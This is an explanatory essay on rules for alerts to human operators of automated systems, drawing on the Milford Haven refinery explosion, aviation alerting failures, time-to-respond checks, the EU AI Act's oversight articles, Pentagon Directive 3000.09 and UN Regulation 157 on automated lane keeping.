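# Rules for effective alerts to the human operators of autonomous systems

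## What an alert has to achieve, and how it fails

Automated systems fly aircraft, run refineries and pipelines and steer some cars, but most still rely on a person for situations they cannot handle. An alert is a signal meant to make that person aware of a condition that needs attention or action. Control room staff usually call it an alarm. Regulators in several industries already have rules on alerts, and accident investigations show what those rules need to cover. A refinery explosion in Wales is one of the clearest cases.

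On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, and over the next few hours staff shut down every unit it fed except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A control valve had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no working outlet, filled it, and escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle that much liquid. A pipe failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, and the resulting cloud ignited about 110 metres away. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

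In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, which left less than five seconds for each alarm if they shared them evenly. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists failures of maintenance and management as well, but three of its findings concern the operators directly. There were too many alarms, and the system ranked them badly. The displays gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not see that far more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. Their training had not prepared them for a long and stressful upset.

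### The chain from condition to effect

For an alert to lead to a safe outcome, the system must detect the dangerous condition and present the alert. The operator must then notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the action must take effect on the system. Each step depends on the one before, so a failure at any step prevents the alert from leading to a safe outcome.

At Milford Haven, several steps failed, and louder or brighter alarms would not have fixed any of them. The valve's false reading interfered with detection. Alarms came so fast that it was hard to notice any one of them, and the displays made it hard to understand what the alarms meant together. The staff also made the wrong decision by trying to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down.

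Regulators differ on how much of the chain from sensor to response belongs to the alert. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, says an alert's success depends on the complete alert function, which comprises the sensor, the processing of the signal, the urgency assigned to it, and the light, sound or vibration that the crew perceives. An alert must also carry the information the crew needs to identify the condition and work out any corrective action. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says an alarm that a company counts as protection against a major accident should include the sensor, the annunciator (the device that presents the alarm), the operator's response, and the equipment through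 which that response works. An inspector can therefore ask how reliable the operator is, as with any other component.

The operator is usually much less reliable than the electronics. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical assumption that, in a well-designed system, the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with monitoring of those arrangements, a company may achieve one in a hundred, and HSE does not accept claims of a lower rate. If, for illustration, the equipment fails one time in a hundred, independently of the operator, the equipment and operator together fail with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9%. Perfect equipment would lower that only to 10%. Improving the operator's figure to one in a hundred, with the equipment unchanged, would lower it to about 2%.

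Even this calculation is optimistic, because the links tend to fail together. The storm that upset the plant at Milford Haven also set off the alarms that overwhelmed the operators. The alarm-management software firm exida reproduces figures from the process-safety standard IEC 61511 that put a trained person's chance of failure at 0.01% to 1% without stress and 50% to 100% under stress. The first range is more generous than HSE would allow. The second suggests that an alarm that works well on a quiet day may offer almost no protection during the emergency it was installed for.

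Aviation has the best count of where the chain breaks. Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (2017), worked through accident reports at NASA's Ames Research Center, looking for the point at which alerting had failed the crew. He had finished 46 events, mostly fatal accidents, and found an alerting failure in 42. Some events involved two hazards, which brought the total to 54 failures:

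| Where the chain broke | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| No alert for the hazard | 17 |
| Crew did not detect the alert | 11 |
| Crew did not understand it | 6 |
| Crew chose the wrong action | 16 |
| Crew gave it too low a priority | 0 |
| Crew chose correctly but carried the action out badly | 4 |

A rule that required only an alert for each hazard could have helped with the failures in the first row. In the other 37, an alert already existed. In five ground-proximity events the crew flew on towards terrain while the warning was active, perhaps because they were focused on something else. Early Boeing 737s signalled a loss of cabin pressure with a horn alone, which crews could confuse with the alert for a wrong take-off configuration. The aircraft gained a light to tell the two apart only in 2011, after an accident in 2005.

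Mumaw's cases also show how a failure early in the chain puts more demand on the later steps. In 11 events the aircraft became too slow, and either no alert came or the crew missed a purely visual one. Nine of those went on to the next stage, an approaching stall, where the stick shaker vibrates the pilot's control column. Pilots noticed the shaker, but in nine of the 13 events that reached this stage, their response was quite different from the correct one. In two cases the pilots had never been trained to respond to a stall warning.

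As Mumaw acknowledges, these figures cannot show how often alerts fail, because they come from accidents and nobody keeps a comparable record of alerts that crews handled well. He also categorized the events himself, using reports written by others. A smaller count from another industry matches his on one point. In a study of 11 vessel overflows, described in an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), most failures were in detecting or diagnosing the problem. It was much less common for operators to know the right action but perform the wrong one. The two counts appear to differ more on failures in choosing an action, partly because AIChE counts a wrong action that follows from a wrong diagnosis as a diagnosis failure.

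Approval processes do not yet reflect this evidence, at least in Mumaw's experience. He says the certification of aircraft alerting systems relies heavily on the subjective opinions of pilots and other experts, who place significant value on the mere presence of an alert. Few reviewers formally examine the rest of the sequence.

### The basic terms

A rule that covers the whole chain needs terms for its parts, but people use these terms loosely. The US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) listed FAA documents that reserve "alert" for serious or abnormal conditions, and one standard for satellite navigation equipment defines the word even more narrowly. Some researchers use "alarm" for immediate danger and "alert" for danger that is coming soon. The broad senses below suit a general rule better, because the same chain applies to all of these signals.

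| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | A signal from a system meant to make a person aware of a condition that needs attention or action | The stick shaker vibrates as an aircraft nears a stall |
| Operator | The person expected to respond to the alert | An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging |
| False alert | An alert for a condition that does not exist | A broken sensor sets off a fire warning for a sound engine |
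| Nuisance alert | An alert for a real condition that is unnecessary or inappropriate at that moment | A low-altitude alert sounds for a steep descent that the pilot is about to level off |
| Missed alert | A condition that needed an alert and produced none | An airliner slows dangerously and the flight deck stays silent |
| Workload | The demand that all of an operator's tasks, not only alerts, place on that person's time and attention | A controller talks to four pilots while a conflict alert sounds |
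| Alarm flood | A period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them | The last 11 minutes at Milford Haven |

An alarm flood is usually defined as more alarms than a person can manage, as in the OPC Foundation's *AlarmFlood*, an entry in an industrial software standard. A common threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Each operator at Milford Haven, taking half the alarms, received roughly twelve times that. The rate a rule should permit depends on the operator's workload.

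The distinction between false and nuisance alerts causes the most trouble in practice. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Rice and Corvin, 2020), a review of research for the FAA, gives the example of a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast. The household calls this a false alarm because there is no fire, but the device correctly detected smoke, so the alert was a nuisance. The label depends on the condition the alert is meant to detect. The same problem arises when two aircraft fly curved approaches to parallel runways. For a moment they head towards each other, and the software predicts a collision that the published routes will prevent. The alert is a nuisance if the condition is "on present headings these aircraft will meet", but false if the condition is "these aircraft will collide". A company reporting its false-alert rate to a regulator could reclassify many alerts by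 rewording the condition, so the rule has to name the condition for each alert.

Labeling an alert as false or as a nuisance also helps engineers choose the right repair. A false alert usually comes from a faulty sensor or faulty processing, and under the FAA's definition it always does. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, so replacing the sensor won't stop it.

Both kinds damage later links in the chain. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts increase the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the alerts, to the point where they may ignore a real one. Sometimes people switch an alert off. A review by Ruskin, Rice and Corvin notes that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had inhibited a combustible gas alarm for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake people at night. The effect does not always appear,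 though. The same review describes an archival study of air traffic controllers by Wickens and colleagues (2009), which found no strong evidence that false alerts made controllers slower or less likely to respond. Many had dealt with the problem before the alert came.

### Three kinds of operator

That last finding is about controllers, who are watching the traffic anyway. An operator who is not already watching could need far more from the same alert.

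Some operators, such as air traffic controllers and pilots at the controls, supervise continuously. *A Handbook for Signal Design* (Ruskin, Rice and Ruskin, 2022), an interim guide for the FAA, describes controllers who follow the aircraft in their care and often resolve a conflict before any signal. For them an alert is a backstop, and many alerts arrive too late to be useful. The handbook cites one estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude alerts in en route airspace needed no controller intervention. But it is dangerous to assume that continuous supervision is reliable. Mumaw traces the patchy development of alerts for airspeed and bank angle to a belief that pilots were monitoring both effectively, which he calls generous for many operations. Seven of his 11 low-speed events had no alert for low speed.

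Other operators are doing something else when the alert comes. A driver may be reading while the car drives itself down a motorway, or someone who has set an AI agent to work may have turned to another job. When the car's system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, an alert asking the driver to take control. The driver has to notice the alert, put the book down, look up and work out what the traffic is doing before making any decision, which takes time that a continuous supervisor would not need. A rule telling such operators to keep watching would not make them continuous supervisors, because people find it difficult to monitor highly automated systems for long periods, as Ruskin and colleagues report in their review. If the operator does not respond, safety depends on the fallback, which is whatever the system does by itself to reach a safe condition.

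The remaining group watches many systems from a distance, such as remote supervisors of driverless vehicles or the staff of a central control room. HSE cautions that when companies centralise control, communications often suffer and operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant, which they then know only through its sensors. A person standing beside the closed valve at Milford Haven might have found the fault, but the control room's screens showed the valve as open. Remote operators also have to know where an alert came from, a question the other two kinds of operator seldom face. The last link depends on a connection, since a correct command achieves nothing if it never reaches the vehicle. A storm or a network failure can also affect every system at once, so a supervisor who copes easily with one stopped vehicle may have to deal with thirty, even if each alert would be adequate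 on its own.

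## Choosing the kind of rule and who must comply

A regulator who wanted to prevent another accident like the one at Milford Haven could write the duty in at least four ways. Each example clause below is meant to get an operator to stop the flow into an overfilling vessel in time.

| Kind of rule | Example clause |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed number | No operator may receive more than ten alarms in any ten minutes |
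| Design requirement in words | The display must make the most urgent alarm easy to identify in all foreseeable conditions |
| Required result in tests | In a simulated storm, at least 90% of trained operators must stop the flow within five minutes |
| Management plan | The company must write an alarm management plan, follow it and review it every year |

A rule that sets a fixed number is the easiest kind to check. Most control systems record every alarm, so an inspector can count them from the log. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, includes such a rule. It generally gives a driver at least ten seconds to answer a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. But the regulator needs good evidence for the number and has to revise it when the technology changes.

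A company can also meet the number in ways that make alerts worse. It can delete useful alarms, which replaces an alarm flood with missed alerts, or merge twenty specific alarms into a single "check the unit" alarm. Averages can also hide floods. The 275 alarms at Milford Haven came in 11 minutes, but they would have added only 0.06 alarms per ten-minute period to the average for a 30-day month, which has 4,320 such periods. The example clause uses the words "any ten minutes" for that reason.

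A design requirement stated in words is easy to write and can cover designs nobody has thought of yet. The US rule on aircraft alerts, which requires signals that crews can readily detect and understand, is mostly of this kind. The difficulty comes at approval, when a specialist has to judge whether the display is good enough and the company can dispute the meaning of every adjective. A company can comply on paper by handing over screenshots, a table ticking off each word of the rule, and a letter from experts who already know the system. This evidence doesn't show how a tired operator would read the screen at night. Mumaw's complaint that reviewers of aircraft alerts value the mere presence of an alert describes how this kind of rule works in practice.

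A required result comes closest to what the regulator wants, because the test covers the whole chain from signal to action and leaves the company free to choose the design. It is also the most expensive option. To be 95% confident that operators fail less than one time in ten, a regulator would need to see 29 of them succeed in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. For one failure in a hundred, the best figure HSE accepts, the number rises to 299, which is more operators than most control rooms employ. An inspector can watch the tests, or repeat some with operators the company did not choose. Without that check, a company could rehearse the scenario beforehand, pick its best staff and run the test at the start of a shift. Even in an honest test, operators who know they are being tested expect an alarm, which makes it easier to notice.

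A management plan suits sites that differ widely, and it is the only one of the four that deals directly with what changes after approval. The US pipeline control room rule depends heavily on such written procedures. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes a similar duty for systems already on the market. Under the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, companies must base their monitoring on a written plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. A plan takes staff time every year. The inspector reads it, compares it with the records and asks operators whether they recognise it. Because the company sets its own targets, it can write an undemanding plan and follow it perfectly. A template helps small companies, but it also lets others copy it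 without thinking about their own alarms.

A regulator can combine these rules so that each covers a gap in another. Tests with operators are worth their cost for the few conditions that could kill people quickly. Numerical limits suit measures that an inspector can read from a log, such as alarm rates. Requirements stated in words can cover the rest of the design, and a plan can cover the years after approval, provided the regulator approves its targets.

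### Who should carry each duty

The regulator also has to decide who must comply. The simplest principle is to give each duty to whoever can fix the failure.

The maker controls the sensors, the condition that triggers the alert, and how the alert looks and sounds. An airline could warn its pilots that the horn on early Boeing 737s had two meanings, but separating the two signals required changing the aircraft.

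The deploying organisation controls staffing, shifts, training, maintenance and permission to switch an alert off. The gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon stayed inhibited for a year, and a duty on the alarm's maker would have done little to prevent that. A duty on the maker of a stall warning would likewise do little for pilots who have never practised responding to one.

Individual operators control much less. A rule can reasonably require them to complete their training, arrive fit for work, leave alerts switched on unless someone with authority agrees otherwise, and report alerts that mislead them. A duty to respond to every alert may be impossible to meet. At Milford Haven, it would have put two people in breach of the law every few seconds. Any duty to respond should apply only while the organisations have kept the time budget and the workload within their own limits.

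This division of duties tends to fail for settings that the customer can change. A maker may ship software with a sensible alert threshold, and a customer may then raise it to get fewer alerts. Unless the rule makes one of them responsible for each setting, each can blame the other after an accident.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers more kinds of system than any other law with a duty of this sort. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, along with safety components in gas, water and electricity supply. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. A general-purpose AI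 agent that a company uses to tidy its files probably falls in neither group.

Article 14 is a design requirement in words. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems, with appropriate interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It never mentions alerts, but several of its clauses match links in the chain. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

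- monitor the system and detect anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- decide to disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

That list does not include noticing an anomaly. An alert is usually the only practical way for an operator who is busy with something else to learn of one, so a regulator could argue that a system without alerts fails the test of effective oversight. It would be harder to argue that a system fails because operators have too little time or too much work, since Article 14 sets no limit on either. The stop function works only if somebody uses it, and the article does not require a fallback for when nobody responds.

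The article's third paragraph lets providers build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The easiest way to comply on paper is therefore to ship a system with no alerts and write that a trained person must watch the screen at all times. Providers must build measures in only "when technically feasible", so an inspector should ask why an alert was not feasible and whether anyone could watch the screen for that long.

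Article 14 sets only one fixed number, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. An inspector can easily count two signatures but cannot tell from them whether the second person looked at the match or only at the first signature.

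The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the oversight measures and the maintenance it needs. The list doesn't name the rate of false and missed alerts or the time allowed for each alert, which a deployer would also want when deciding how many operators to employ. A provider could report one overall accuracy figure and leave the deployer unable to tell whether its staff will receive two false alerts a day or two hundred. A rule written specifically for alerts should explicitly require the alert error rates and the time allowed for each alert.

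The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Authority matters because an operator who needs a manager's approval to stop a system has less time to act than the designers intended. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

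These duties are broad, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it sets no staffing level. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but an inspector would learn more by asking that person what the last alert meant and whether they could have stopped the system.

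Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer as an employee. The duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which fits the principle of assigning each duty to whoever can fix the failure. A doctor in sole practice could be a deployer, though, because the Act's definition includes individuals who use a system professionally.

Under the Act, someone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The amendments then require the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one, and many providers of general-purpose software may prefer to set this restriction.

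The amendments weakened one duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company that gives staff a short online course has probably complied. This may be the Act's only training duty for people who oversee AI agents outside the high-risk categories.

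### When the Act's duties apply

Most of this is not yet in force. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for one group and 12 months for the other. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates:

| Systems | Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- |
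| Annex III uses, such as hiring or gas supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption for older systems could discourage improvement, since a provider might hesitate to redesign a poor alert if doing so brought the whole system under the Act.

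Many of the systems that depend most on alerts are products listed in Section B of Annex I, to which Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Section B includes cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, and the amendments added machinery, including many industrial robots. The Commission is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the laws on those products. Someone drafting a rule for remotely supervised vehicles therefore cannot rely on Article 14 to fill gaps. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit Article 14 and the neighbouring requirements where the product's own law gives equal or better protection, and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027.

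### The draft standards

Companies that must meet a requirement like "effectively overseen" usually want something more exact, which technical standards provide in EU product law. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has requested and accepted for the purpose, is presumed to have met the legal requirement. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes that this is only one way to comply.

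The standard meant for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. In February 2026, human oversight was to share a standard with logging and transparency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but by August it had its own. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft covers every sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened the draft to public comment until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

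DIN charges from €105.20 for the text but publishes the contents list free, and the headings address alerts more directly than Article 14 does. They include reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, testing for automation bias, and transition to a safe state. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The last two roughly correspond to an operator who has turned to other work and one who is watching all the time. Other headings cover conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on residual risk, which could narrow the loophole in Article 14(3).

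Headings don't show how strict the clauses beneath them are. A clause on reaction timeframe might require the provider to measure how long people take to react, or only to write down an estimate. The measurement would be a required result, while the estimate would be a plan that a company could write without testing anyone.

The draft oversight standard may also change a good deal. The same committee's draft standard on quality management failed to win enough votes in its public enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Following the oversight standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The first high-risk duties are due in December 2027, so providers may have little time between the final text and the deadline.

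The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, argues that neither the Act nor its technical standards are likely to settle the hard legal and political questions in the essential requirements. This is a serious worry for fundamental rights, where people disagree about what counts as harm. It applies less to alerts, because engineers can measure how quickly a person can respond, though somebody still has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

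ISO/IEC 42105, an international document, also offers guidance on human control and monitoring. An inspector could use it as a source of good practice but would struggle to cite a failure to follow it as a breach. Public comment in Germany on DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) closed on 16 February 2026, and ETUC gives 19 February as the end of the international ballot.

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), with a self-assessment questionnaire. In one of its examples, a physical fault in a smart insulin pump corrupts a blood measurement, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it. The guide presents this as a failure of supervision. But a doctor who saw only the corrupted measurement might well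 have approved the dose, just as the operators at Milford Haven trusted their screens. Whoever supervises the system needs an independent way to discover the fault.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is shorter than the AI Act and in some respects more specific. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. The January 2023 edition requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military must also train operators and commanders, and periodically review that training, so that they understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

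The directive goes further than Article 14 on fallbacks. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. A weakness of the interface clause is that its standard is what a trained operator can understand, so a department that finds operators confused can blame the training and leave the display unchanged. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, writes that an interface gives people control only if it is highly usable and they have adequate training, and that both become harder to achieve as weapons gain more autonomy. A rule should therefore require separate evidence that the interface is usable and that the training is adequate.

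The directive is due for an update, so anyone borrowing the 2023 wording should check whether a later edition has replaced it. President Trump signed a memorandum on national security AI on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that it orders the update. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing over how the Pentagon should define autonomous weapons.

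The operator's role may also be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The revised doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the forecast comes true, a person who now starts each action will instead have to notice when to stop one, and the clauses on interfaces and training will matter much more.

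The legal force of a document affects whether people follow it. The directive binds the department's own staff, but the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring, are set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of ten officials, each working on a military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction. The division that helps teach the guidelines was also short of staff. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026. The survey covered only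 ten of more than 300 projects, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but a design requirement expressed in words depends on having people who can interpret it.

### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person in the right position and with the right tools can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight those policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. In his view, the policies also cause harm, because promising human oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the human operator.

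In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed at her job, but the alert came too late to give her a real chance to recover. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

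I think the best reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns people judging predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody knows the right answer at the time. An alert about an overfilling vessel has a correct response, and a company can measure how often its operators give it. But this reply applies only to alerts that somebody has tested, and operators might do badly in those tests. Mumaw's pilots mostly responded wrongly to a stall warning they had noticed.

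In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person can make a system worse, but they think lawmakers should say what the person is for and then regulate the person and machine together, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. A defender of the AI Act could add that Article 14 comes on top of requirements for accuracy and risk management, and that its duties fall on organisations. That answers the charge that the Act itself shifts blame to the operator, but a prosecutor or an employer could still blame the operator under some other law, as happened in Tempe.

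The strength of Green's objection depends on what would happen without the person. It is strong for a car that can stop safely by itself, which may not need a driver to rescue it. An aircraft at 30,000 feet cannot simply stop, so removing the pilot means trusting the automation with everything. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review, but he does not propose removing people.

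A rule on alerts can adopt most of this by reversing the burden of proof. The company would have to show that operators can do the task before counting them as a safeguard. If it could not, it would have to provide an adequate fallback or keep the system out of service. The rule could also require investigators to establish whether the maker and the deploying organisation met their own duties before considering the operator's conduct. In the Tempe crash, investigators would then have considered the alert, which sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, before the operator's phone use.

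## Checking that a person has time to respond

Before a company counts an operator as a safeguard, it should have to show that the operator has enough time to respond. The alert in the Tempe crash came too late for any choice of sound, colour or wording to make it effective. A rule should therefore address an alert's timing first and its design second.

The check compares the time budget with the time the operator needs to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time budget runs from the alert to the last moment at which a response can still prevent harm. If the operator needs longer than that, the alert comes too late to prevent the harm.

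A hypothetical storage tank has room for 20 cubic metres above the level that triggers the alarm, and liquid enters at 60 cubic metres an hour, so it will overflow in 20 minutes. The valve that stops the flow takes three minutes to close, which leaves a time budget of 17 minutes. An operator who can close the valve from the control room might need five minutes, mostly to check that the alarm is real. If someone has to walk across the site and turn the valve by hand, the response might take 18 minutes, and the same alarm fails the check. If a pump fault doubles the flow, the tank will overflow in ten minutes, the budget falls to seven, and even the control room operator has only two minutes to spare. The company should therefore calculate the budget for the fastest upset it can reasonably foresee.

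A company can make the time look sufficient when it isn't by starting the clock when the hazard begins instead of when the alert sounds, or by leaving out the time the equipment takes to respond. Allowing only as much time as a typical operator needs is also a mistake, because about half of all operators are slower. The rule should name the share of operators who must respond in time, such as 95% or 99%, and the company should count operators who are tired or were doing something else when the alert came.

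### If the time is too short

Sometimes a company can fix a failed check by triggering the alert earlier or by shortening the response, for instance by fitting a motor to the valve. If it can't, the rule should require an automatic fallback. For the tank, that could be a switch that closes the valve at a set level. The alarm can still sound so that staff know why the flow has stopped, but the company may not count the operator's response as protection.

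The fallback also takes time, which leaves the operator less time to respond. If a car will reach a closed lane in 25 seconds and needs nine seconds to stop, the driver has at most 16 seconds to respond. After that the car must start braking, even if the driver seems about to take over.

Some systems, like the aircraft at 30,000 feet, can't reach a safe condition on their own. If an alert for such a system fails the check, the lack of a fallback doesn't make the alert acceptable. A regulator can restrict the system to conditions in which the operator has enough time, or refuse approval.

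### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how a regulator can turn these ideas into exact times in seconds. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed for long periods without driver input. They may run at up to 130 km/h, and only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Only automated systems, not assisted driving, may let the driver disengage from the driving task, according to a text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The figures below come from the version in force since 4 January 2023, and anyone who has to comply should check for later supplements.

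When a takeover request must start depends on whether the event that requires it is known in advance. For a known event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds, the shortest time the regulation normally gives the driver. It needs about another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit during the fallback. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, a distance the car takes about 19 seconds to cover, including braking.

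Other events are unexpected, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The car must then issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may not leave the driver enough time to respond. At 130 km/h, roadworks that the sensors detect 200 metres ahead are only about 5.5 seconds away. The regulation therefore requires the car to keep driving throughout the request. The car may slow down, and must stop if an obstacle blocks its path. If only braking at 5 m/s² or harder could prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

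| Time since the takeover request began | What the car must do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both; switch off any film or game on its own screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, and keep it escalated |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin to stop by itself if the driver has not taken over |
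| About 19 seconds at the earliest, from 130 km/h | Reach a standstill, if it brakes steadily at 4 m/s² |

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the clause sets no maximum. After a severe failure, however, such as the loss of an essential control unit or the brakes, the car may begin to stop immediately. The driver then has no guaranteed time to respond, so the alert serves only as information.

The regulation also covers drivers who could not respond to any request because they have fallen asleep or climbed into the back. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. Otherwise it must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or the use of a control. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must give a distinctive warning, and if the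 warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

A driver who fell asleep just after giving the required signs could go undetected for 30 seconds. The warning could then last another 15 seconds, and the takeover request at least ten more. A car that used each limit in full would begin to stop at least 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of being awake, having travelled about two kilometres at 130 km/h. A manufacturer can shorten this delay, since the car may treat the driver as unavailable at any time, for instance when it detects closed eyes.

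The fallback, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, must bring the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach. A car that can change lanes by itself may move to the hard shoulder, while other cars must stop in their own lane and are limited to 60 km/h. Afterwards the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the engine is restarted. That should discourage drivers from letting requests expire on purpose.

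Under this design, if the driver takes longer than ten seconds to respond, the car normally stops rather than crashes. The ten seconds are therefore not strictly a time budget, because the car should remain safe after they end. But a car that stops on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it, so the number of drivers who respond too slowly still matters.

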